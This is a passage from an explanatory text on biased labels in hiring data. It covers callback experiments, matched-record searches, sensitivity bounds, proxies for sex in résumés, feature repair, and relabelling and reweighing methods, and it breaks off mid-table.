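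Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the two groups were equally qualified on average. In terms of the equation, $t_g$ was the same for both, so the gap had to come from the employers' errors. A similar experiment on the employer in the running example could rule out history B. However, it could not distinguish A from C. If the employer hired 30% of the fictitious men and 15% of the equally qualified fictitious women, the fair rate might be 30% for both or 22.5% for both. (In practice, these experiments usually stop at the callback, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's did, so they do not measure bias at the interview or in the final offer.)

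Among weaker résumés, those with Black names got 27% fewer callbacks than those with white names, and the gap grew to 38% among stronger résumés. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a developer who raised every Black applicant's chances by the same proportion would correct too little for stronger applicants and too much for weaker ones.

Employers also differed. About 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks, 8.4% to more callbacks for white names, and 3.5% to more for Black names. An employer who called one white applicant and no Black applicants may have been prejudiced, or may have picked one of four good résumés roughly at random. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, reanalysed the data and estimated that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 13% of the jobs. In the experiments they studied, discrimination was slight in most jobs and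 heavy in a few. They also found that two white and two Black applications per job are too few to identify the discriminators reliably. They estimated that with ten applications per job, a regulator could catch 7 to 10% of the jobs with discrimination while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others.

Kline and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to find out which companies discriminate. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, with eight applications for each job and up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company. About 24% of the applications received a response within 30 days. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating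 against Black applicants, and expected no more than 5% of these identifications to be wrong.

A big enough experiment can show that a particular company discriminates, but it is much less helpful for finding the wrong labels in that company's files. Suppose a developer had records of 1,000 Black applicants to employers like these and knew the average bias exactly. About 770 of the applicants would have received no response, and the average implies that about 21 of those 770 would have received one if they had had white names. The average does not distinguish these 21 from the other 749 or so, who would have heard nothing either way. It would also understate the number of wrong labels if some employers favoured Black names and so offset part of the bias against them, although the experiment's results are consistent with none of the 108 companies doing so.

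The average gap between groups can also be zero when many decisions are biased. In the same experiment, men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A correction based on the average would have left all their records unchanged.

An experiment measures how recruiters behave today, but training data may come from decisions that other people made ten years ago.

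### Searching the records for matched applicants

Old records contain men and women with similar features, so perhaps a computer could find the equivalent of a correspondence experiment in them. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a way to do this in 2011. For each rejected woman, their method finds the women and the men whose features are most like hers and compares how the employer treated the two groups. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which compares this method with a newer variant, uses groups of 15 to 250 people and a 5% significance level. It mentions 30 as a common group size in tests without an algorithm.

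Suppose the employer hired 12 of the 30 men most similar to a rejected woman, but only five of the 30 most similar women. A gap this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, so the search would flag her case. The search therefore seems to provide a list of particular decisions to reconsider, which an average bias cannot provide.

But the search can compare applicants only on features in the data. Bertrand and Mullainathan designed their experiment to avoid this weakness. Researchers have far less information than employers, so two people who look alike in a dataset may have looked very different to the recruiter. If history B is true and the women lacked some unrecorded experience, the search will flag the same women as it would under history A. Even if prejudice explains the whole gap, hiring women at the men's rate would have meant hiring seven of the 25 women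 the employer rejected, and the comparison does not show which seven deserved the job.

The search can also miss discrimination. If prejudiced managers gave a woman poor references, it will match her with men who also had poor references and may find that the employer treated them all alike. The newer variant is meant to avoid this by comparing her with men whose records resemble the one she would have had as a man. To estimate that record, the developer has to supply a causal model of how sex affects each of the other features. If the developer is wrong about which differences between men and women result from discrimination, the matches will be wrong.

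### Does an algorithm make discrimination easier to detect?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination is easier to detect in a program's decisions than in a recruiter's. Recruiters may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know the reason themselves. With a program, an investigator can change one feature of an application and run it again, and can look up which outcome the developers trained the program to predict and which data they used. This makes it easier to work out whether a gap in hiring rates comes from the choice of outcome, the choice of features, the scoring rule, or a difference between the groups that predates their applications. The argument depends on rules that require companies to keep their training data and design records. Without such rules, the researchers warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

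Collier's discovery at St George's fits this argument well. He could hardly have obtained such a clear answer by questioning the selectors.

The argument is much stronger for detecting a model's bias than for cleaning its training data. Histories A, B and C leave the same records, so the same training procedure would produce the same model from each, and no test of that model could show which history had occurred. A test might show that the model marks down graduates of women's colleges, but not whether the recruiters had been wrong to reject them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that training data may be a product of discrimination, and say that an algorithm removes the bias of unstructured human judgment only "conditional on getting objectives and data right". Still, an investigator who learns that a model predicts past hiring decisions at least knows to ask how the employer made them.

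### Reporting a range

A developer who cannot determine how many labels are wrong can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a result depends on that number. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The label records whether the police arrested the defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

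Researchers tested a risk tool called COMPAS by assuming that the records of Black defendants were correct but that some share of white defendants, $\alpha$, had reoffended without being caught. For each value of $\alpha$, they calculated how well or badly the tool could be predicting reoffending, depending on which white defendants had escaped arrest. In the recorded data, a white defendant who was arrested again had a higher score than one who was not about 69% of the time, where 50% would be no better than guessing. If $\alpha$ was 5%, the same figure for actual reoffending, rather than arrest, could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If $\alpha$ was 12%, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the range was 51% to 84%. The extreme cases may be unlikely, but the researchers note that the data alone generally cannot rule them out.

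Small values of $\alpha$ could also change conclusions about fairness. COMPAS scores appeared well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. An $\alpha$ of 7% might be enough to make the scores miscalibrated for reoffending, regardless of which white defendants had escaped arrest. In a second dataset, from Pennsylvania, the scores appeared miscalibrated, and an $\alpha$ of only 3% could have accounted for that.

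The same approach works for hiring. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all female applicants who were qualified but rejected, and assume for now that the recruiters made no other mistakes. The last column shows how a model that copied the recruiters' decisions perfectly would treat qualified women.

| $\alpha$ | Qualified women out of 1,000 | Fair impact ratio | Qualified women whom the copying model rejects |
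|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (history B) | 150 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.09 | 240 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.15 (history A) | 300 | 1.00 | 50% |

The employer could narrow this range by asking outside assessors to reread a random sample of rejected applications with signs of the applicant's sex removed. Among every 100 rejected women, they should find about 18 who were qualified if history A is true, none if history B is true and nine if history C is true. This would provide evidence from outside the recorded labels, but only if the assessors were fair and the applications contained everything that mattered. It would not correct biased references or recover what happened in an interview.

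*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' bounds and then varies the assumptions behind them. It warns that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can create "a false sense of security". The hiring table above leaves out history C, for example, because it assumes that every man the employer hired was qualified. If a share $\beta$ of all male applicants were unqualified but got jobs anyway, the fair impact ratio would be

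$$\frac{0.15+\alpha}{0.30-\beta}$$

In history C, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.075 and the ratio is 1.0. If $\beta$ were zero, which allows for no errors about men, the same $\alpha$ would give a ratio of 0.75. An employer confident in its recruiters could set $\beta$ to zero, cap $\alpha$ at 0.02 and report a range of 0.50 to 0.57, but the range would be narrow only because the employer had assumed there was little prejudice.

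## Removing race and sex from the features

An employer that cannot tell which of its recorded labels are wrong might change the features instead, so that a model cannot treat men and women differently. The simplest change is to delete the field for each applicant's sex, but a model can infer a missing attribute from the remaining fields without anyone having planned it. St George's application form had no field for race, and the school deduced it from names and birthplaces.

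### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a protected trait. Suppose the employer in the running example deletes sex from its records and history A is true, so that men and women were equally qualified but the recruiters hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women. Suppose also that some combination of hobbies, college and choice of words picks out a set of 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are women. The employer will have hired 165 people from this set (135 women and 30 men) and 285 of the other 1,000 applicants. A model trained on these records without data on sex will therefore score people in the set at 16.5% and everyone else at 28.5%. The average score is 17.7% for women and 27.3% for men, so nearly two-thirds of the original 15-point gap remains.

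Weaker proxies produce a much smaller gap in average scores. If the set had contained 600 women and 400 men, the gap would have been 0.6 points.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found a similar pattern in real data. They changed a share of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, trained models without the protected trait and tested them on the original labels. In a census dataset where sex could be predicted very well from the other features, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. The gap between how often the model correctly identified high-earning men and high-earning women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. In an employment dataset with much weaker proxies for ethnicity, the same treatment left the gap at 5 points. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the effect also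 weakened within a single dataset as the researchers removed the features most correlated with the trait.

Hiding gender in a résumé requires deleting a surprising amount of text. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. To rule out differences in occupation, they matched each man's résumé with a woman's that showed the same level of degree, a similar amount of experience and similar skills. They then trained classifiers to guess gender as they removed more and more text.

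The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be a man than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier gives 100%.

| Text removed from the matched résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | Word-based model | 85% |
| Names and contact details | Word-based model | 78% |
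| Also hobbies and words such as "waitress" | Word-based model | 75% |
| The same | Larger language model | 82% |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Larger language model | 72% |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Larger language model | 54% |

The larger model can use phrasing and context as well as single words. Its most revealing terms included "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet", "skincare" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, for women. The adverb "collaboratively" was associated with women and "aggressively" with men. The last two rows of the table probably overstate how well these deletions hide gender, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the classifier afterward. A new classifier might predict gender from words that the old one did not use.

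Other studies show how easily a developer could overlook a clue to race or sex. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) removed colleges as well as names from applications, since a historically Black university or a women's college can signal race or gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026), a study of German résumés, also had to neutralise job titles, which often have a male and a female form in German.

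### When a proxy also matters for the job

A developer could keep deleting features until none revealed an applicant's sex, but this would also delete information about who can do the work. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 450 jobs, and 500 of the men and 250 of the women have managed a team. Of the applicants with this experience, 60% would do well in the job, compared with 20% of the others, regardless of sex. An employer who hires at random from the 750 experienced applicants will hire about 300 men and 150 women, so women are hired at half the rate of men (an impact ratio of 0.5). About 270 of the 450 people hired will do well.

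If the developer deletes management experience because it is a proxy for sex, and the employer has no other information about the applicants, it will hire about 225 men and 225 women. The disparity disappears, but only about 158 of the new employees will do well. Women who have managed a team also see their chance of getting a job fall from 60% to 22.5%.

Parasurama and Sedoc looked for this trade-off by training a second model to predict which applicants received a callback. Removing terms that revealed gender did not make its predictions worse until the AUC for predicting gender had fallen to about 70%. The losses beyond that point are harder to interpret because the test treated the recruiters' callbacks as the right answers. The model may have lost information about skills, or it may have become worse at reproducing any preference the recruiters had for men.

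With enough data, an extra feature won't make a model less accurate if the labels are right or contain only random errors, since training can give the feature no weight. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an extra feature can reduce accuracy if the labels are biased.

Suppose that, among applicants with the same degree and experience, 30% are qualified, whatever college they attended. Recruiters hire 15% of those from women's colleges, who make up a tenth of the group, and 30% of the rest. A model that includes college as a feature will predict 15% for graduates of women's colleges and 30% for everyone else. A model without that feature will predict 28.5% for everyone, which is slightly too low for most applicants but much more accurate for graduates of women's colleges. Its mean squared error, measured against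 the true 30%, is a tenth of the first model's.

The general result compares a full model with one that leaves out a feature:

$$\text{error added on the true label} = \text{error saved on the recorded label} - 2C$$

Both errors are mean squared errors. $C$ is the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the true label among applicants who are alike in the remaining features, so it is positive if the full model tends to rate the better of these applicants higher. In the college example, $C$ is zero because the college an applicant attended gives no information about whether they are qualified. Including the feature then raises the error on the true label by as much as it lowers the error on the recorded label. The developer can observe the drop in error on the recorded label, and would probably take it as a reason to keep the feature.

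Dropping a feature always helps if $C$ is zero or negative. In a linear model, $C$ is negative if the feature's coefficient has opposite signs when predicting the recorded label and the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer crimes to get the same arrest record where there are more police, so if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is probably less likely than the other to commit another crime.

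Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health data that contained both kinds of label. Hospitals wanted to enrol patients with complex needs in a special programme, but the usual algorithm predicted future medical costs, which tend to be higher for white patients than for equally sick Black patients. The researchers trained one model on all 150 available features and another on the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients.

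The result does not settle what to do about management experience, which predicts both hiring and good work. Calculating $C$ also requires the true label, which in the hospital data was later illness. An employer that has data only on hiring decisions has to judge whether a feature is relevant to the job.

### How much prejudice passes through text

Isley and colleagues added prejudice to admissions officers' scores to measure how much of it a model inherits through proxies, and to compare several ways of preventing this. The original scores, for a master's programme in public policy, ran from 4 to 20, and most were between 10 and 17. For each applicant, the researchers drew a random number with mean $b$, then added it to the score if the applicant was a man and subtracted it if the applicant was a woman. They varied $b$ from 0 to 2.5. When $b$ is 1, a man scores an average of two points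 higher than an equally good woman.

Each application was mostly text: a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Statistical models take numbers as input, so developers often convert text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each number on its own usually has no obvious meaning. Isley and colleagues used 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document, added some other data but not gender, and trained a linear model to predict the altered scores.

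They then ran a correspondence experiment on the model. They made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and mentions of groups such as sororities, and compared the scores. The average advantage of the male version should be

$$\text{inherited bias} = \text{baseline bias} + 2b\,(\bar{\pi}_m - \bar{\pi}_f)$$

The baseline bias is the advantage that the male version would have had if the model had learned from the true labels. $\pi$ is the probability that the applicant is a man, given only the features, and $\bar{\pi}_m$ and $\bar{\pi}_f$ are its averages over the male and female versions. The difference between the two averages measures how much the features reveal gender.

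The factor of 2 comes from how a model predicts the effect of prejudice on a score when it cannot see gender directly. Prejudice adds $b$ points to a man's score and subtracts $b$ from a woman's, so if the applicant is a man with probability $\pi$, the best guess of the effect is $b\pi - b(1-\pi)$, or $b(2\pi - 1)$. If a change of name and pronouns raises $\pi$ by some amount, the guess rises by $2b$ times that amount.

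The estimates were −0.64 for the baseline bias and 0.91 for the difference in $\pi$. For $b = 1$, the formula gives

$$-0.64 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.91 = 1.18$$

Making the same application look as if it came from a man would therefore raise its score by about 1.2 points. The baseline is uncertain by 0.56 in either direction, so the increase could reasonably be from about 0.6 to 1.7 points. If the features had contained no information about gender, the difference in $\pi$ would have been zero and the model would have learned none of the added prejudice.

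A classifier could predict applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, which means that, given a random man and a random woman, it would mistake which was which about four times in a thousand. The AUC for distinguishing white from non-white domestic applicants was 91.9%.

The researchers also simulated a programme that admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As $b$ grew, the share of women among those admitted fell, and at $b = 2.5$ almost no women were admitted. The average true score of the class fell too, because the model was admitting weaker men in place of stronger women.

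The formula works only if the added prejudice is unrelated to anything in an application except gender. This was true by design here, but real prejudice may vary with other parts of an application. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, for instance, the racial gap in callbacks was larger for stronger résumés.

### Redaction, orthogonalization, marginalization and rubrics

Isley and colleagues tried four remedies on the same applications.

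Redaction removes signs of gender from the text before the computer converts it to numbers. "She" becomes "they", and a placeholder replaces the name. The male and female versions of an application are then identical, so the model must give them the same score. But a classifier could still distinguish real men's redacted applications from real women's with an AUC of 81.3%. The correspondence experiment can't detect these remaining differences, because it changes only the signs that redaction removes. A model trained on redacted text can show no bias in such an experiment and still give lower scores to the kinds of applications that women tend to submit.

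Orthogonalization alters the numbers instead of the text, so that none of them is correlated with gender. If it removed every trace of gender, any selection based on the numbers would contain men and women in the same proportions as the applicant pool. In the running example, the employer would hire about 225 of each, which would be right in history C but wrong in history B. In the admissions data, this method left moderate bias and selected a class with lower true scores than the rubric method described below. The researchers think it probably removed real differences between the male and female applicants.

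With marginalization, the developer leaves gender in the embedding and tries to cancel its effect. The model scores a male and a female version of each application, and the applicant receives a weighted average of the two. As with redaction, a correspondence experiment will find no bias. Marginalization generally worked better than redaction or orthogonalization, but it can cancel a gender difference that reflects real qualifications. When $b$ was zero, the original model gave female versions an average of 0.64 points more than male ones. Averaging the versions with equal weights would lower each woman's score by about 0.3 points and raise each man's by about the same amount. The advantage for women seems to have been a proxy for qualifications that the embedding had missed, since the officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for applicants' qualifications.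 Cancelling the advantage therefore penalised women for no good reason. Marginalization admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric method, and a less academically prepared class.

The researchers propose starting with no features and adding only those that matter. They worked with admissions officers to write a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Most came from transcripts. The researchers used a language model to fill in the values from each application, then trained a simple model to predict the altered scores from those values alone.

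These features were weak predictors of gender (AUC 61.7%), and the resulting model showed almost no bias at any level of $b$. It also admitted the most gender-balanced class and the one with the highest true scores. It did well on past grades and standardised test results, but was not always the best. Adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the altered scores but worsened predictions of the true ones, as the work of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would suggest.

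The comparison favoured the rubric because the researchers based it on the officers' scoring guide, revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgments, and then used those same officers' scores as the true labels. A more independent check used first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who had enrolled in 2024. After the researchers inflated men's grades and lowered women's, the rubric model again selected students with higher real grades than the embedding model did. However, grades were available only for students the school had admitted.

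A rubric also fails to protect against prejudice through its own entries. In another test, Isley and colleagues added points for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric model still showed almost no bias between male and female versions of an application, and it admitted more women than the embedding model did. But it learned to overvalue the favoured subjects because they were in the rubric. As the advantage given to those subjects grew, the true scores of the class it admitted fell, eventually below those of the embedding model's class.

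The researchers list other limits. Writing a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and people may disagree about what belongs in it. Leaving out group membership prevents a model from using it where it is medically relevant or where a policy deliberately considers it. The experiment covered only applicants to a single master's programme. An employer whose managers can't explain what they look for would probably find the method much harder to use.

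### Repairing a feature

If a feature is a single number, such as years of experience, a developer can keep it and remove only the difference between groups. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, devised a repair that preserves each applicant's rank within their own group. The developer ranks men and women separately by experience, then gives everyone at a given rank the median of the groups' values at that rank, which for two groups is the midpoint.

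With five men and five women, the repair looks like this:

| Rank within own sex | Man's years | Woman's years | Repaired value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Highest | 12 | 8 | 10 |

In symbols, an applicant from group $g$ with the original value $y$ receives

$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_g(y))$$

where $F_g$ converts a value into a rank within the group, and $F_A^{-1}$ converts that rank into a value in the common distribution. The recorded labels stay as they were. A model trained on the repaired feature can still learn that recruiters preferred experienced applicants, but it can no longer use experience to guess who is a woman.

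A partial repair moves each value only some of the way:

$$\bar{y}_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\bar{y}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a man with four years of experience would count as having 3.5 years and a woman with four years as having 4.5. With a full repair, the man would count as having 3 years and the woman 5.

The reason for going this far is that Feldman and colleagues prove a link between guessing sex and failing the four-fifths rule. Whenever men and women are selected at different rates, the decisions can be used to guess an applicant's sex. Suppose someone sees only the employer's decisions and guesses that everyone hired was a man and everyone rejected was a woman. This is wrong for the 70% of men who were rejected and the 15% of women who were hired, an average error of 42.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

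More generally, if a selection fails the four-fifths rule and $\beta$ is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, the same guess has an average error of at most $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$. For a $\beta$ of 0.15, that is about 48.1%. So if nobody could guess sex from the features with an average error of 48.1% or less, no model that used only those features and hired 15% of women could fail the rule. This standard is very demanding because the features can be at most barely more informative about sex than a coin toss, and redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3% would fall far short of it.

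The repair handles one feature at a time, so combinations of features may still reveal sex. If experienced men tend to have low test scores and experienced women tend to have high ones, repairing experience and test scores separately will leave that pattern in place. The repair also requires values that can be put in order, which rules out most of the text in a résumé.

The effect on accuracy varied widely. A full repair of the census data for sex reduced balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high and low earners, from about 74% to 72%. Repairing a German credit dataset for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, and Feldman and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from copying discrimination.

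The employer also has to know each new applicant's sex to decide whether to adjust four years of experience to three or five. The same experience then counts for more if the applicant is a woman, which may be unlawful. Feldman and colleagues note that a developer could instead rank people within some other category. They compare this to a Texas rule that admitted the top tenth of every high-school class to the University of Texas. The rule ranked students within their schools and not by race, though school and race are correlated.

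### Are the groups really equal?

The repair treats a woman with four years of experience as equal to a man with six. Three of its inventors, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, examined when that makes sense in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the feature that stands in for it. For example, an employer may want to know how well applicants understand a job, but can only observe how many years they have spent in similar ones. Since nobody can observe the quality, every method of making fair decisions has to assume something about it.

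The assumption called "what you see is what you get" holds that the feature measures the quality well for everyone. Two applicants with equal experience then understand the job about equally well, and a fair employer should treat them alike. The assumption called "we're all equal" holds that men and women as groups understand the job about equally well, so a large gap in recorded experience must come from the way employers measure it. For example, recruiters could have counted men's informal work as experience but not women's. The repair relies on this second assumption, as do other methods that aim for equal selection rates.

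Each approach does harm if its assumption is false. If the men in the table do understand the job better, the repair will make the employer reject some of them in favour of women who understand it less well. If the records understate what the women know, treating people with equal recorded experience alike will carry that error into hiring decisions. Friedler and colleagues show that neither approach works under both assumptions, so a developer has to choose between them.

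Some people would treat groups as equal even if they thought the groups differed. If a gap in school grades comes from the quality of neighbourhood schools, an admissions office may decide that applicants should not suffer for it. This choice leads to the same mathematics as assuming that the groups are equal, but data on applicants' abilities cannot show that the choice is wrong, because it is a view about what admissions should achieve.

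An employer who only wants to undo its recruiters' prejudice does need to know what caused the gap. A full repair would be wrong for history B, and it would overcorrect if only part of the gap came from prejudice. If prejudice accounted for 90 of the 150 "missing" women, fair recruiters would have hired 240 women alongside the 300 men. Some value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 might produce the right result, but the developer couldn't choose it without already knowing how much of the gap came from prejudice.

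## Correcting the labels or their weights

Repairing the features leaves the recorded labels as they were, including any that prejudiced recruiters got wrong. A developer can instead change some of the labels before training, or give some records more weight than others. Either method requires data on the sex of past applicants during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without it.

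### Relabelling borderline applicants

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several methods of this kind. In one, called "massaging", the developer trains a preliminary model on the uncorrected records and uses it to score everyone in them. The developer then relabels the highest-scoring rejected women as "hired" and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men as "rejected", until men and women have the same hiring rate. A second model, trained on the altered records, screens new applicants.

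The number of pairs to relabel is

$$M = (p_m - p_w)\,\frac{n_m n_w}{n_m+n_w} = 0.15 \times \frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{2{,}000} = 75$$

where $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the hiring rates and $n_m$ and $n_w$ the numbers of applicants. In the running example, 75 women become "hired" and 75 men become "rejected", so the records now show 225 of each. The total stays at 450, which suits an employer with a fixed number of jobs, and no other way of equalising the rates at that total changes fewer labels.

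Kamiran and Calders pick borderline applicants because changing their labels should disturb the model least. But the preliminary model learned its ranking from the same recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters avoided graduates of women's colleges, the model will give those graduates low scores, and they will be among the last women whose labels the method changes to "hire".

In the example that Kamiran and Calders use to explain the method, equalising the acceptance rates of men and women also widens the gap between native and non-native applicants, which they do not mention. The example has ten invented applicants, and the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. One swap equalises the rates. Following the ranking, the method promotes a native-born woman and demotes a man of foreign origin, who was the only one of the four non-native applicants the employer had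 accepted. After the swap, all six native applicants are accepted and all four non-native applicants are rejected.

### Reweighing and resampling

A less intrusive method, reweighing, keeps every label and gives each record a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if hiring had nothing to do with sex, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Half the applicants are women and 22.5% of all applicants got jobs, so hired women should make up 11.25% of the records. They make up 7.5%, so their weight is 11.25 / 7.5 = 1.5.

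| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| Hired women | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| Rejected men | 700 | 1.11 | 775 |
| Rejected women | 850 | 0.91 | 775 |

During training, the computer multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight. An error of 1.31 counts as 1.97 for a hired woman and 0.98 for a hired man, so correcting the error for the woman reduces the total error more.

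Reweighting can cancel the effect of a proxy. In the earlier example of a set of 900 women and 100 men, a model trained on the raw records scored people in the set at 16.5% and everyone else at 28.5%. With the weights, the hired people in the set count as 225 and the rejected ones as 775, and the same is true outside it, so the model scores everyone at 22.5%.

Some training software cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe ways to change how often each kind of record appears. In preferential sampling, the developer duplicates the records of the 75 lowest-scoring hired women and the 75 highest-scoring rejected men, and deletes those of the 75 highest-scoring rejected women and the 75 lowest-scoring hired men. The totals match the last column of the table, but only borderline applicants' records are duplicated or deleted.

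Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on several datasets, including 48,842 American census records used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features, the share of men predicted to earn that much was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. Deleting sex from the features left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling reduced it to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Relabelling also did well, while reweighing generally removed less of the gap. They measured accuracy against the unaltered labels, because any other measure would have required assumptions about who had been mislabelled.

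A model trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced predictions. Suppose that 500 of the men and 250 of the women in the running example were experienced, meaning they had managed a team, and that the employer hired 60% of the experienced applicants of each sex and nobody else, for a total of 450 hires. Relabelling would change the labels of 75 experienced women to hired and 75 experienced men to rejected. The records would still show 450 hires among 750 experienced applicants, so a model not given applicants' sex would still score experienced applicants at 60% and everyone else at zero. Reweighing would lower the 60% only to 59%. With either method, the model would still select women at half the rate of men.

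A model given sex as an input would learn to favour experienced women over experienced men. In the relabelled records, the employer hired 90% of experienced women and 45% of experienced men, although the real recruiters had treated the two groups alike.

### Which history do equal rates fit?

Relabelling produces records with 225 hired men and 225 hired women, whatever the recruiters did. Of the three histories that could have produced the original records, only history C had 225 qualified people of each sex. The table shows how many of the 2,000 records have wrong labels before and after the correction. The number afterwards depends on which applicants the ranking picks, so the table gives the best and worst cases.

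| History | Wrong labels before | After, at best | After, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (300 men and 300 women qualified) | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| B (300 men and 150 women qualified) | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| C (225 men and 225 women qualified) | 150 | 0 | 300 |

In history A, the method with a perfect ranking would promote 75 of the 150 qualified women whom the recruiters had turned away. The other 75 would still be marked "rejected", and 75 qualified men whose labels had been right would now be marked "rejected" too. The method spreads the errors evenly between the sexes but does not reduce their number.

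That may matter less if the employer uses the model only to rank people. After reweighing, the model in the proxy example scored both sets at 22.5%, although 30% of each was qualified in history A. The scores were too low, but they no longer put women below men. An employer with 450 jobs and 600 qualified applicants must turn some away, and could reasonably hire 225 of each sex.

In history B, there was nothing to correct. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage that reweighing does in this situation by simulating 3,000 datasets with accurate labels and training models with and without the weights. Its examples are mostly medical, so a positive label means that a patient has a condition, and a missed case is a patient with the condition whom the model labels negative. In the worst combination, one group made up 20% of the population and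 had the condition at a rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighing raised the share of that group's cases that the model missed by six percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members.

The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, so the models had become fairer by the usual measure. But about three-quarters of that improvement came from a higher rate of missed cases in the smaller group, not a lower rate in the larger one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The pattern held for six kinds of model. In hiring, the equivalent harm would be to reject additional qualified applicants from whichever group had more of them.

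Kamiran and Calders do not claim to recover the true labels. They would also apply their methods to a bank whose repayment records are accurate but whose model uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether an applicant's family could help with a mortgage. They think a bank should not judge people that way even if doing so improves its predictions.

There is a case for history C, however. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, describe recruiters who assess everyone's qualifications fairly, then add a few points for men and subtract the same number for women. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the adjustment is five points. A woman who deserves 72 gets 67 and fails, a man who deserves 66 gets 71 and passes, and a woman who deserves 90 passes anyway. The mistakes all occur near the pass mark, and if similar numbers of men and women have scores in that range, about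 as many men wrongly pass as women wrongly fail. Relabelling equal numbers of borderline men and women is then a sensible way to undo the mistakes.

Real prejudice may not work like this. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a larger racial gap in callbacks among stronger résumés, where a fixed adjustment should matter less. (Since fewer than one résumé in ten led to a callback, even the stronger ones may have been close to the borderline.)

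### Gaps that other attributes explain

Žliobaitė and colleagues wanted to avoid overcorrecting. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into, and within departments there was a small bias in their favour. Equalising the overall rates would have increased that bias.

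They propose splitting a gap into a part that some legitimate attribute explains and a part that it does not, and correcting only the second part. They illustrate this with an invented university with two programmes and 2,000 applicants, 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
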